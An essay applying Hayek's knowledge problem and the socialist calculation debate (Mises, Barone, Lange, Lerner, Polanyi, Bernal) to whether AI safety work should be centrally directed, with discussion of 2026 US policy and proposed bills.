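# Dispersed Knowledge, the Socialist Calculation Debate and the Case for Decentralized AI Safety Strategy

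## The argument and four forms of central direction

In economics, the knowledge problem is the difficulty a central planner faces in gathering what millions of people know about their own circumstances. The economist Friedrich Hayek stated it most famously in 1945, during a long dispute over whether a socialist state could run an economy without markets. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. If nobody can gather the knowledge this effort needs, then perhaps it should not have central direction, in which one body decides what others work on, what they fund or what they are allowed to do.

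### Three premises

The argument is that making AI safer takes a great deal of knowledge, most of it held by people working on specific problems. An engineer might learn that a certain safety test is easy to fool, or a grantmaker that a little-known researcher finishes what she starts. Much of this knowledge goes out of date within months, and much of it is never written down. A central body would need all of it to decide well for everyone, but would get only a late and incomplete summary. It is therefore better to let the people who have the knowledge act on it, adjust to what others are doing, and change course when something fails.

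That paragraph contains three separate claims:

1. The dispersal premise: the knowledge needed for good decisions lies scattered among many people, and nobody can gather it in time.
2. The signal premise: independent actors receive signals that fit their decisions together.
3. The correction premise: people notice mistakes, can survive them, and bear the cost of the ones they make.

The dispersal premise is about local knowledge, which is what a person knows about particular circumstances because of where they are and what they do. Some of it is merely tedious to pass on, and some is tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Minton, in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, gives a shopkeeper's hunch about how much to stock as an everyday example.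 A researcher's feel for when a training run is going wrong is plausibly another. But Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge available. The premise is therefore strongest where safety work depends on particular circumstances and weakest where it depends on published general findings.

In a market, the signals are mostly prices. A price signal is a change in price that leads people to use more or less of something without needing to know why the price changed. Hayek's example was tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek wrote that the first premise is not enough by itself, because the "man on the spot" who makes the decisions still has to fit them into what everyone else is doing. Safety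 findings have no market price, so AI safety needs another kind of signal.

Hayek wrote less about correction, though his examples depend on it. An inefficient manager quickly wastes the firm's profit, and when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in. In such cases the loss soon becomes apparent, and much of it falls on whoever caused it. Externalities break that link because they are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision, as when an AI agent breaks into the network of a hospital that never dealt with the agent's developer. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so people tend to supply too little of it. A freely published method for catching deceptive models comes close to being a public good, since a rival that spent nothing on the research can use it the next day.

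An imaginary case shows why the conclusion needs all three premises. Suppose that engineers at one company discover that a popular monitor, a program that watches AI agents for bad behaviour, misses a whole class of it. The dispersal premise holds, since only these engineers know about the flaw. If the monitor were a commodity like tin, its price would move and other companies would start to rely on it less. As things are, the others learn of the flaw only if the engineers publish it or talk, and their employer may prefer that they do neither. If the others carry on as before, they might discover the flaw through a small incident and fix it, or through a very large one that nobody can undo. If most of the damage would fall on outsiders, they have little reason to look for the flaw. Only some of these versions end well, although the knowledge starts out equally dispersed in all of them.

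Scattered knowledge is a reason to expect a central body to decide badly, but not a reason to expect independent actors to decide well. If the signals are poor or the mistakes are unsurvivable, a central body still may not do better, because it may be just as ignorant and its mistakes may be larger. Hayek asked whether it is easier to give one authority all the scattered knowledge or to give separate people the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. For AI safety, the answer could well differ from one decision to the next.

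### Where the argument comes from

No single text states this argument in full. Its parts are spread across economics, philosophy of science, law and forum debate. In the winter 2024–2025 open thread on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, a first-time poster called GravitasGalore asked whether anyone had engaged deeply with Hayek's essay in relation to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The poster also asked what to read on how distributed AI development changes the risks, compared with older scenarios in which a single dominant AI emerges early. One reader's question is weak evidence, but it suggests there was no standard work for a newcomer to find.

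The parts of the argument are easier to find. Hayek supplies the first two premises, for an economy with prices. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads him as arguing for decentralization in general, not only against central planning. The argument needs such a reading to apply to research or regulation, but outside a market it loses the price system, which half of the original argument relied on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply Hayek's point to an economy with very powerful AI, and argue that such AI could shift where control belongs by codifying local knowledge that used to be tacit. Their subject is who should hold decision rights in firms and in society, which covers much more than safety work. The correction premise is found mostly in work by philosophers who study how science weeds out error and by lawyers who write about liability.

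### Who decides now

AI safety work consists of several loosely related jobs. Some researchers try to train systems that reliably pursue the intended aims. Others try to understand what happens inside a trained model, or design controls meant to work even if the model's aims are bad. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. Policy specialists draft rules and work out how a government could enforce them.

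Control over this work is already divided, though very unevenly. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make the most consequential decisions: what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Research groups at universities and nonprofits choose their own questions, within the limits of what funders will pay for. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to anything unreleased.

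The US government has so far relied mainly on requests. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal officials vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Fortune (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order explicitly forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

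Deadlines for the accord followed in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of the month, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor under contract and a public timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some states have gone further than Washington. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

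Observers disagree about how much central direction this amounts to. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which implies that the voluntary arrangements have some force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) thinks they have too little. About two weeks before the accord, it joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations in a letter asking the Senate to have government, not AI companies, set binding standards. The signatories wrote that the companies' existing transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

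### Four things that central direction can mean

People who argue about centralising AI safety may have in mind a shared research plan, a dominant funder, a regulator or a single AI project. These differ most in what the central body can do to someone who disagrees with it.

A shared plan for the research field gives a central body almost no power, because researchers who think the plan is wrong can ignore it. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, holds that the field needs better coordination and that a good plan is part of the answer. Such a plan becomes central direction only when funders or employers start to enforce it, and until then it may even help independent people fit their work together. The common worry is that an early plan would draw effort away from an idea that looks unpromising but later proves to be the one that works. Even if that worry is entirely correct,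 it gives no reason to oppose licensing, because an agency can block a dangerous model without judging which line of research will succeed.

A dominant funder can refuse to pay for work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so if its staff misjudged a line of work, the people pursuing it might have had no other source of funding. The obvious remedy would be more funders with different tastes. But funders who disagree about grants could consistently consult the same research plan and want a single strong licensing agency.

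One form of central direction is a regulator with the power to license or block AI models. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills of this kind in the US Congress as of early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the bills differ greatly in how much the government would need to know. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards.

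The objection that officials know too little about frontier models to write good standards for them is a strong one against the SAFE AI Act and a much weaker one against the FRONTIER Act. It does not apply to a state-run AI project, which would employ the engineers whose knowledge the agency lacks. Knowledge also gets lost on the way up a large hierarchy, but that is a different objection and would need its own evidence. There can also be more than one regulator. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and the ARI letter, although it insisted on binding federal standards, asked Congress to leave the states free to add their own.

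A single state or international project is the most centralized of the four forms, since a dissenter would have nowhere else to build the most capable systems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note on merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its best guess, offered with considerable doubt, is that a merger would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor and much closer ties to the US government. But the note also calls it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between several projects. So its objection to a single project does not apply to a regulator, and even relies on one.

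Most of that case concerns power, but parts of it bear on the premises. Forethought points out that when there are several projects, more people outside any one of them have the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, which supports the correction premise. Competition might also push companies towards safer systems, to the extent that customers want safety and can tell which systems are safer. That condition is demanding, and it is another form of the signal premise.

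An objection to a national project may apply only partly to an international one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a work-in-progress note on the pros and cons of an international project and the best form it could take. One reason to share control among countries is to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, which is similar to the main danger of a merger under the US government.

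Arguments for central direction are also hard to transfer from one form to another. Every additional project that trains AGI is another chance for somebody to build a system with the wrong aims. That is a reason to want few AGI projects, but not a reason to want few grantmakers, because a second grantmaker doesn't add that risk.

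## What the socialist calculation debate established

Economists developed the dispersal and signal premises during the socialist calculation debate, which ran from 1920 into the 1940s. They disagreed about whether a state that owned every mine, factory and railway could make sensible decisions about using them. State ownership on that scale is far more ambitious than a licensing agency. People who cite the debate today usually have Hayek's 1945 essay in mind, but that essay came late, and some of the earlier arguments depend much more heavily on prices than his does.

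### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He allowed his imaginary socialist state to keep money and its citizens to trade consumer goods among themselves. If people swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials could see the rate and ration accordingly. But the state would own all the capital goods, such as steel and machine tools, which people want only for making something else. Nobody would buy or sell these goods, so they would have no prices.

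His main example is a new railway. Officials have to decide whether to build it and along which route, and each option uses a different mixture of labour, iron, coal and machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one route takes 5,000 more tons of steel and the other takes 400,000 more hours of work. At $800 a ton and $20 an hour, the extra steel costs $4 million and the extra labour $8 million, so the steel-heavy route is cheaper. If shipyards and carmakers then bid steel up to $2,000 a ton, the extra steel costs $10 million and the labour-heavy route becomes cheaper. An official without prices could list the tons and hours correctly and still not know which route costs society more.

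Hayek made the same point in his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection by Pierson, Mises and colleagues that included an English translation of Mises's essay. He distinguished engineering problems, which have a single fixed goal, from economic problems, which arise when several goals compete for the same resources. One engineer's method might leave a lot of land and little labour for other uses, while another's does the reverse, and technical facts can't settle which leaves more overall.

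Mises argued that the state could not rely on hours of labour instead. He compared two products that each take ten hours to make, using a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The first product requires eight hours of direct work and two units of the material, and the second requires nine hours and one unit. A planner counting only labour hours would treat the products as equal, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

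He also considered letting state enterprises trade with each other, so that a coal syndicate could sell coal to an iron syndicate. He argued that no real price would form unless each syndicate owned what it traded, and then the system would no longer be socialist. This is the least argued step in the essay, and Lange later attacked it directly. The closest the essay comes to defending it is in a later part, where he argues that managers will not behave like owners unless they stand to gain and lose like owners.

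Mises concluded that "Socialism is the abolition of rational economy," but he limited this claim in two ways that matter for AI safety. He accepted that planners could manage if nothing ever changed, because they could keep copying the last arrangement a market had produced. He also accepted that a state-owned enterprise can still calculate if a market economy surrounds it, because it can use the market's prices. A government AI project would be such an enterprise, since it would buy chips and hire engineers at prices that other buyers help to set. So the impossibility claim doesn't apply to such a project, and still less to a regulator or a foundation.

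### Barone's equations

Twelve years before Mises wrote, the Italian economist Enrico Barone worked out what a planner would have to solve. In a paper reprinted as an appendix to Pierson and colleagues' volume, he began with a competitive economy and asked what determines its prices and quantities. He treated everything as unknown except three things: the capital each person has (including their ability to work), the technical relations between inputs and outputs, and the way each person would divide their income between spending and saving at any set of prices.

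For *m* products, *n* kinds of existing capital and *n′* kinds of new capital, he counted 3*m* + 2*n* + 2*n′* unknowns. An economy with 100 products, 50 kinds of existing capital and 10 kinds of new capital would have 420. The equations that tie them together express fairly ordinary conditions:

- People's purchases and savings depend on all the prices.
- The existing capital has to suffice for everything that uses it.
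- Savings have to pay for the new capital.
- The cost of a product is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its price.
- Under free competition, the price of a product equals its cost.

The fourth condition, for a product that uses amounts *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on of various inputs with prices *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, is simply cost = *b*₁*p*₁ + *b*₂*p*₂ + … Barone found one more equation than he had unknowns, showed that one of the equations followed from the rest, and concluded that the system was determinate. (Matching the counts does not actually prove that a sensible solution exists. Mathematicians proved that later, under extra assumptions.)

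A ministry that wanted to get the most out of the country's resources would face much the same equations. Even if it abolished prices in the shops, its accounts would still contain something that worked like prices. For this reason, some economists held that Barone and Vilfredo Pareto had answered Mises before he wrote. Machaj (2023), in *Neoclassical Cruising Around the Misesian Challenge*, writes that the socialist H. D. Dickinson took up this position in 1933 and that Lange and Joseph Schumpeter also promoted it for a while.

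Barone was less hopeful. He thought that solving the equations on paper would be a gigantic task, though not an impossible one. But he ruled out knowing the *b*s in advance, because producers find the cheapest way of combining inputs by experiment, often only by building at full scale. In an introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the economist Jacek Kochanowicz puts Barone on Mises's side of the practical question.

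### Lange's board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that nobody has to solve the equations. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he proposed a Central Planning Board that announces prices, which managers of state-owned firms must treat as fixed. Households choose their purchases and jobs as they would in a free market, as Friedman explains in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*. The board raises the price of anything in shortage and lowers the price of anything in surplus. Lange wrote that it could start from random prices, though in practice it would start from the existing ones and make small adjustments.

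This example of the procedure uses invented numbers for electric motors. At a price of *p* dollars, users want 1,000 − 10*p* motors and managers find it worth making 10*p* − 200. The board knows only how many motors users ordered and how many the factories made, not the formulas. It raises the price by $3 for every 40 motors of shortage and lowers it by $3 for every 40 of surplus.

| Round | Price | Motors wanted | Motors made | Result | Board's response |
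|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 600 | 200 | Shortage of 400 | Raise by $30 |
| 2 | $70 | 300 | 500 | Surplus of 200 | Lower by $15 |
| 3 | $55 | 450 | 350 | Shortage of 100 | Raise by $7.50 |

The gap halves each time, and the price approaches $60, where users want 400 motors and factories make 400. The board finds this price without learning why anyone wants a motor or what it costs to make one. Understandably, many economists found this convincing.

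The procedure works only if somebody can measure the shortage. Suppose 100 factories are waiting for waterproof motors while 100 ordinary motors sit in a warehouse. If the board's records have only one line for motors, supply appears to equal demand and the board leaves the price unchanged. The board could add a second line for waterproof motors, and then a third for waterproof motors that run quietly, but it has to learn about each distinction from someone who already cares about it.

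The procedure also needs repeated rounds, and each takes time, during which some users go without. Supply and demand have to stay the same until the board finds the right price. Suppose that after the second round farmers start to irrigate, and users want 200 more motors at every price. The right price is now $70, which the board has just abandoned. At $55 there is a shortage of 300, so the board's rule raises the price to $77.50, which is too high again. The size of the steps matters too. If the board had moved the price by $5 for every 40 motors of shortage or surplus, it would have gone from $40 to $90 and then down to $15, getting further from the right price each time. To choose a good step, the board needs a rough idea of how strongly people respond to price, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

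Sellers overshoot and customers wait in markets too. But a firm that makes waterproof motors can set its own price for them the day it notices a queue, without asking anyone to create a new category.

A central body that tried to steer AI safety by trial and error would be worse off than Lange's board. The board could detect a shortage when warehouses emptied, but there is no comparable signal when too few people are checking whether models conceal their aims. And if an error causes a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct it.

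Some of the sharpest early criticism of Lange came from a fellow socialist, Abba Lerner of the London School of Economics. Lange had told managers to minimise their average cost, and wanted each industry to produce until the price equalled that average. In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) objected that output should depend on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. If a plant turned out to be too big, another motor might cost $30 to make, while the average cost, including the equipment, is $50. To a customer who would pay $40, the motor is worth more than the resources needed to make it, but a manager who insists on covering average cost will not make it. Lerner's rule was to produce anything that sells for at least its marginal cost.

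Lerner thought that Lange had copied the end state of perfect competition, which a changing economy never reaches, instead of asking what was good about it. His own rule is useful even when the economy is far from that state. But a firm that follows it may be right to run at a loss, so a loss no longer shows that its managers have done badly, which weakens one of the market's ordinary ways of catching mistakes.

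Lerner also caught a plain error in Lange's proposal to pay citizens a share of the national income, a "social dividend", as a percentage of their wages. He supposed that one job paid £2 a week and a less pleasant one £3, with a dividend of 100 per cent, so that total incomes were £4 and £6. A worker who was just willing to do the unpleasant job for the extra £2 could move to the other job and receive £5. He would be £1 better off than he needed to be, and the move would reduce society's output by only £1. The dividend had therefore been drawing people into the higher-paid job for no good reason. According to *Capitalism as socialism*, Lange revised his text in important respects after Lerner's criticism. If a real board had adopted the first version, the mistake would have affected every worker in the country at once.

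### Hayek's reply

Hayek first answered Lange in a 1940 article. He pointed out that much machinery is made to order and has no standard price for a board to adjust, and that a board that revises its prices periodically will always lag behind events. Kochanowicz reports another of Hayek's objections, that the state would need a large number of controllers to check whether managers had chosen the cheapest method.

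Lange promised a reply that autumn but did not publish one for a quarter of a century. We can infer little from the delay. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, thinks the most likely reason is that Lange's own views were moving towards a mixed economy with a full market. In 1945 Lange declined to revise his book because his views had moved so far from it.

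Hayek's 1945 essay examines what economists mean by "data". The word is Latin for "things given", and Hayek asked to whom they are given. Barone's equations treat them as given to the economist who writes the model, but in practice nobody has them all. Schumpeter had argued that when consumers value consumer goods, they thereby also value the steel and labour that go into them, so a planner could work out the value of the inputs from the value of the goods. Hayek replied that this follows only for someone who also knows the supply conditions of every input, because one statement can imply another only in a mind that has both. A proof that the facts would determine the answer for one person who knew them all does not explain how people who each know a few of the facts could arrive at it.

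The knowledge Hayek had in mind is often humble. His examples are a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week, and anyone who has noticed an idle machine. Economists later called this "local knowledge", as Henderson (2024) explains in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, “The Use of Knowledge in Society”*. Henderson's own example is a repairman who charged him $69.95 for five minutes' work and the advice to switch from liquid to powder detergent. The advice was easy to give and solved the problem, but only someone who had seen a lot of streaky dishes could have given it.

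Hayek gives two reasons for not sending such knowledge up to the planner. The first is that it goes out of date, since on his account economic problems arise only because things change. The second is that a central office has to work with statistical totals, which treat things as alike even when they differ in place, quality or some other respect. A decision may depend on exactly those differences, as with the waterproof motors, and even an honest and diligent reporting system would lose them.

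In the tin example, the first people to hear of the shortage turn to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so their users look for substitutes in turn. Through prices, the adjustment reaches people who have never heard of the mine. Hayek wrote that this works because people's limited fields of vision overlap enough to pass the information along. He admitted that the result is never perfect, that the system works less well as prices become rigid, and that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution.

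Hayek accepted the need for planning and disputed who should do it: one authority for the whole economy, or many people separately, which is what he took competition to be. He used "planning" to mean making connected decisions about what to do with the available resources, which every household and business does. Firms do it on a large scale, and in 1937 Ronald Coase had asked why they exist if markets coordinate so well. An AI company could therefore have a detailed five-year safety programme without contradicting anything in the essay. Hayek also mentioned a halfway house, monopoly, in which organised industries do the planning, and remarked that few people like it when they see it. A field in which a handful of frontier developers make the most consequential decisions is arguably closer to that than to the competition he was defending.

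### Too much data, or data that nobody has yet

There are two ways to understand why the planner fails. On the computational reading, the facts exist, but there are too many to collect and too many equations to solve before the answer is out of date. On the epistemic reading, many of the facts do not exist until people make choices, so the planner cannot collect them in advance. An unlimited computer and a perfect reporting system would solve the problem on the computational reading, but would leave most of it unsolved on the epistemic reading.

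Lange came to hold the computational view. When he finally answered Hayek, in an essay published in 1967, he said that an electronic computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market's way of groping towards an answer looked old-fashioned. The economist Duncan Foley wrote in a similar spirit in 2020. Mises, in his view, had claimed that no planner could work out market-clearing prices for millions of goods, just as Alan Turing and others were preparing the ground for machines that could tackle problems of that size. (Turing was eight in 1920, so the timing was looser than that.)

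*The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014) argues that the use of mathematics misled economists, because once they had written the problem as equations, solving them looked like the only difficulty left. In his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeats a joke by his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully checked plan for the following year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years. Fedorenko's complaint is about computation. Maltsev adds a different objection, that without private property even 30,000 years of computer time would not have been enough.

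Hayek gave the epistemic reading its fullest form in a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure". He argued that it would be absurd to hold a race, an examination or a poetry prize if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Firms competing for customers likewise discover what people want and how cheaply it can be supplied, which nobody would have known without the competition. Part of this argument was already in his 1945 essay, where he wrote that keeping costs down takes constant struggle and that two managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs. Lerner's rule requires managers to use the marginal cost, but they find out under pressure how low that cost can go. Still earlier, *Economics and Knowledge* had argued that the truly empirical part of economics concerns how people acquire knowledge.

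Hayek acknowledged that his discovery argument is hardest to test in the cases where it is most interesting. If competition matters because it turns up facts that nobody could have known otherwise, then nobody can check afterwards how close it came to finding all of them.

The argument also proves less against Lange than its admirers tend to suppose. Consumers and workers choose freely in Lange's scheme, so a good deal of knowledge would arise under his board as well. His scheme lacks people who can stake resources on an idea that the board has no category for, such as a new product or a new kind of firm. By 1940 the two sides were comparing systems that both allowed a great deal of local choice. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) treats the socialists' adoption of markets and prices as an implicit admission that Mises had been right. One could just as well conclude that central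 direction comes in degrees, and that a body that sets one number and leaves the rest to others needs to know far less than a body that draws up a plan.

### Who won

For decades most economists thought that Lange had answered Mises. Robert Heilbroner, who studied economics in the 1930s and became a leading American socialist thinker, recalled that the answer had seemed simple because the planning board would only have to watch its warehouse inventories. In 1990 he wrote in The New Yorker that Mises had been right after all. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) retell the episode in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

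The economist Don Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), the most thorough reconsideration of the debate, disputes the usual history, in which Hayek retreated from Mises's position. In that history, Mises claimed that rational socialism was impossible even in theory, and Barone's equations proved him wrong. Hayek then argued only that nobody could solve the equations in practice, and Lange showed that trial and error would solve them. Lavoie argued that Mises and Hayek were both describing a process in which rivals create prices by bidding against each other, while Lange was describing the equilibrium reached once the bidding has stopped. On his account, Lange's solution therefore did not address Mises's argument.

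This fits Hayek's later work very well and Mises's essay somewhat less well. Mises said that an unchanging economy could do without calculation, so change was central to his argument. But he also wrote that no single mind could master all the possibilities of production, which a reader could easily take as a point about computing. Boettke and colleagues cite Israel Kirzner's view that the Austrian economists recognized what was distinctive about their approach only during the debate, which is a reason for caution about reading all of it into a text from 1920. The Austrians also disagree among themselves. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, insists that Mises meant literal impossibility, and that a planner's lack of decentralized knowledge is a lesser objection.

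Lavoie's verdict was once close to a consensus but no longer is. Boettke and colleagues, who themselves favour Mises, describe a series of articles since 2010, including Foley's, that challenge it.

Heilbroner changed his mind because of the Soviet Union, whose record is dreadful. Maltsev writes that the government set 22 million prices, and that by its own statistics 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state shops. This record shows that one form of central planning failed badly, but not how much of the failure came from ignorance and how much from bad incentives. Soviet planners had an official list of missing goods, the signal that Lange's board was meant to act on by raising prices, and the shortages continued. Maltsev also reports that an enterprise's planned profit was a percentage of its costs, so managers did better by spending more. Even a planner who knew everything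 about the economy would have produced waste under that rule.

### What holds without prices

Of the arguments in the debate, Mises's depends the most on prices, and it works differently when applied to AI safety. In his socialist state, final products have prices but inputs do not. In safety work, inputs such as computing power and engineers' time have market prices, but the product, a lower chance of serious harm, does not. A safety team can therefore work out the cheapest way to run a given test, but it can't calculate whether the test was worth running. The director of a national programme and a hundred independent teams would all face this problem, so Mises's point about calculation doesn't favour the independent teams, though other arguments may.

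Mises discussed a similar problem, in which someone planning a waterworks cannot include the waterfall's beauty in the accounts, except perhaps as lost tourist revenue. This did not trouble him, because people who know how highly they value beauty can weigh it against money directly. His answer is reasonable for a waterfall that everyone can go and look at, but less reassuring for a catastrophe whose probability informed people estimate very differently.

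The tin example also requires prices, or something that serves the same function. Hayek thought the underlying problem was much wider than economics. He mentioned language as another case in which people rely on knowledge they do not personally have, which gives some support to those who extend his argument to research or government. But he offered no substitute for prices in those fields, and he wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative system that preserved what was best in the existing one, especially people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge.

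The part of the argument about time and place holds up much better. A quarterly report would probably lose much of the detail in what the engineers in the earlier example knew about the faulty monitor, and it might be out of date by the time anyone read it. This problem would exist even without money. It affects any central body that must rely on summaries, and it gets worse the more detail the body tries to decide.

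Discovery through competition lies somewhere in between. It requires several people trying different things and some way to tell which attempt was better. In a market, customers judge the attempts, and a firm they desert loses money. Hayek's examples of examinations and poetry prizes rely on judges instead of prices. In safety research, reviewers and benchmarks can identify a method that fails on today's models. But nobody can yet reliably say which method will still work on a much more capable system, so having many competitors guarantees variety, not that the best idea will win.

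Decentralization can work without prices when conditions are good, as a small example from software shows. In a comment on Henderson's notes, Kevin Dick describes a startup building a system to manage clothing production worldwide. The chief technology officer had designed a central program to direct every job, and a single error in it could have stopped everything. Dick, with Hayek in mind, proposed that each piece of work carry a record of its own state, its next step and the other steps that had to be finished first. The work could then proceed as soon as those were done, whatever was happening elsewhere. The officer agreed that this was simpler and more robust. But every piece of work in that system followed the same rules towards the same end, and the software could check with certainty whether the previous step was complete. Independent safety groups lack these advantages, because they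 have different aims and often cannot tell whether the work they are building on is sound.

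## How researchers coordinate without prices

Scientists have adjusted their work to one another's for centuries without prices. For example, a chemist might read that a colleague has made a new compound, realize that it would settle a question she had given up on, and change her research plans. If AI safety researchers can respond to each other in this way, the signal premise might hold for them even though their findings have no market price.

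### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of this process in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He begins by asking what would happen if scientists were cut off from each other. People who shell peas together would shell just as many in separate rooms. But isolated scientists would run out of good problems after a while, because new problems come from other people's results. So scientists cooperate, although nobody assigns them their tasks.

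He then imagined a jigsaw puzzle that many helpers have to finish as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces equally and work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If each helper gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the group does hardly better than its best member. They make good progress if they all work on one puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, the rest look for the next step it has made possible. One helper might watch a stretch of the edge and another a pile of pieces, so that whoever is best placed to make a move makes it. Under a single director, the group could see only as many moves as the director could.

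Polanyi called this mutual adjustment, in which each person responds to what the others have already done. He regarded the market as a special case. Buyers and sellers adjust to each other through prices, and scientists do so through published results. But prices also give people a reason to respond, because ignoring them costs money. Scientists face no such penalty for ignoring a published result, so Polanyi attributed their motive to professional standards. They want to do work that other scientists will judge plausible, valuable and original.

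These standards can filter out work that nobody can refute. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up an astonishing amount of energy when they struck a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing. He admitted that dismissing implausible results sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but thought science had to take that risk.

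No scientist understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi's essay explains that scientists can still have common standards because their areas of competence overlap. In AI safety, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models can probably judge a method for detecting deception. The inventor of that method can judge a test for AI agents, and the agent tester can judge whether a proposed rule relies on tests that exist. The first researcher can then have some confidence in the rule without being able to assess it herself.

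A footnote to the essay extends this idea to any spending whose value people cannot express in money. Polanyi suggested that a network of people with overlapping competences might weigh the claims of thousands of government departments against each other. This tentative suggestion is the closest he came to offering a replacement for Hayek's price system. A mistake can also spread through the whole network if people trust their neighbours' judgment.

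The standards also reward scientific merit, which is not the same as making AI safer. An elegant result about small models may win more admiration than a dull check that would have caught a real failure. Researchers may therefore adjust to one another's work perfectly well and still neglect the problems that pose the danger.

### Bernal's case for planned science

Polanyi developed these ideas in opposition to a movement for planned science whose leading figure in Britain was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded his book of the same name, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, disease and war persisted because of outdated political and economic systems, and that a well-funded scientific effort could remove evils that still looked incurable. At a London conference in 1943, he claimed that wartime organisation had shown scientists for the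 first time how to work quickly and effectively.

Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards social benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical", because discoveries are unpredictable and their uses even more so. But the philosopher Márta Fehér argues in *Science and Liberalism* that his jigsaw analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary. For the claim that it does harm, Polanyi relied on another analogy, in which science grows like a living organism and interference can easily destroy it.

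Polanyi also distinguished sharply between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which serves a practical purpose. On Fehér's reading, he accepted that direction does no harm in applied science and may even be needed there. In the 1962 essay he likewise excludes industrial and government laboratories, and grants that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. Much AI safety work is done in industrial laboratories for a practical purpose, and many of the people doing it say it responds to an emergency. Polanyi's argument applies much better to research into how models work internally than to testing a model before release.

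Bernal relied less on command than his opponents suggested. He offered science itself as the model for a planned society and wrote of it, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." His book *The Social Function of Science* also contained a scheme for reforming scientific communication, a lifelong interest of his according to *Red information scientist*, a study of his career. A review from the time describes one part of the scheme, in which microfilm would replace bulky journals and a sorting system would send papers to the people who needed them. Polanyi could have welcomed that part, because it would help researchers see each other's work, like the helpers in his puzzle.

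Governments later adopted much of what Bernal had proposed. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he foresaw in detail the administrative techniques that most industrialized nations were introducing by the mid-1950s. He had assumed that only a socialist state would choose to use them, but market economies also directed research towards public goals, while leaving many scientists free to choose their own problems.

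### Can safety researchers see the puzzle?

Mutual adjustment depends on people seeing each other's results. Polanyi wrote that spontaneous coordination is possible because mature scientists are independent and their results receive "unhindered publicity". Safety research meets the publicity condition only in part. Frontier developers have the most capable models, the computing power to experiment on them and the records of how those models behave in use, and the developers decide what to publish. An outside researcher may spend six months on a method that a developer tried and dropped a year earlier. Developers can read what outsiders publish, so they do most of the adjusting.

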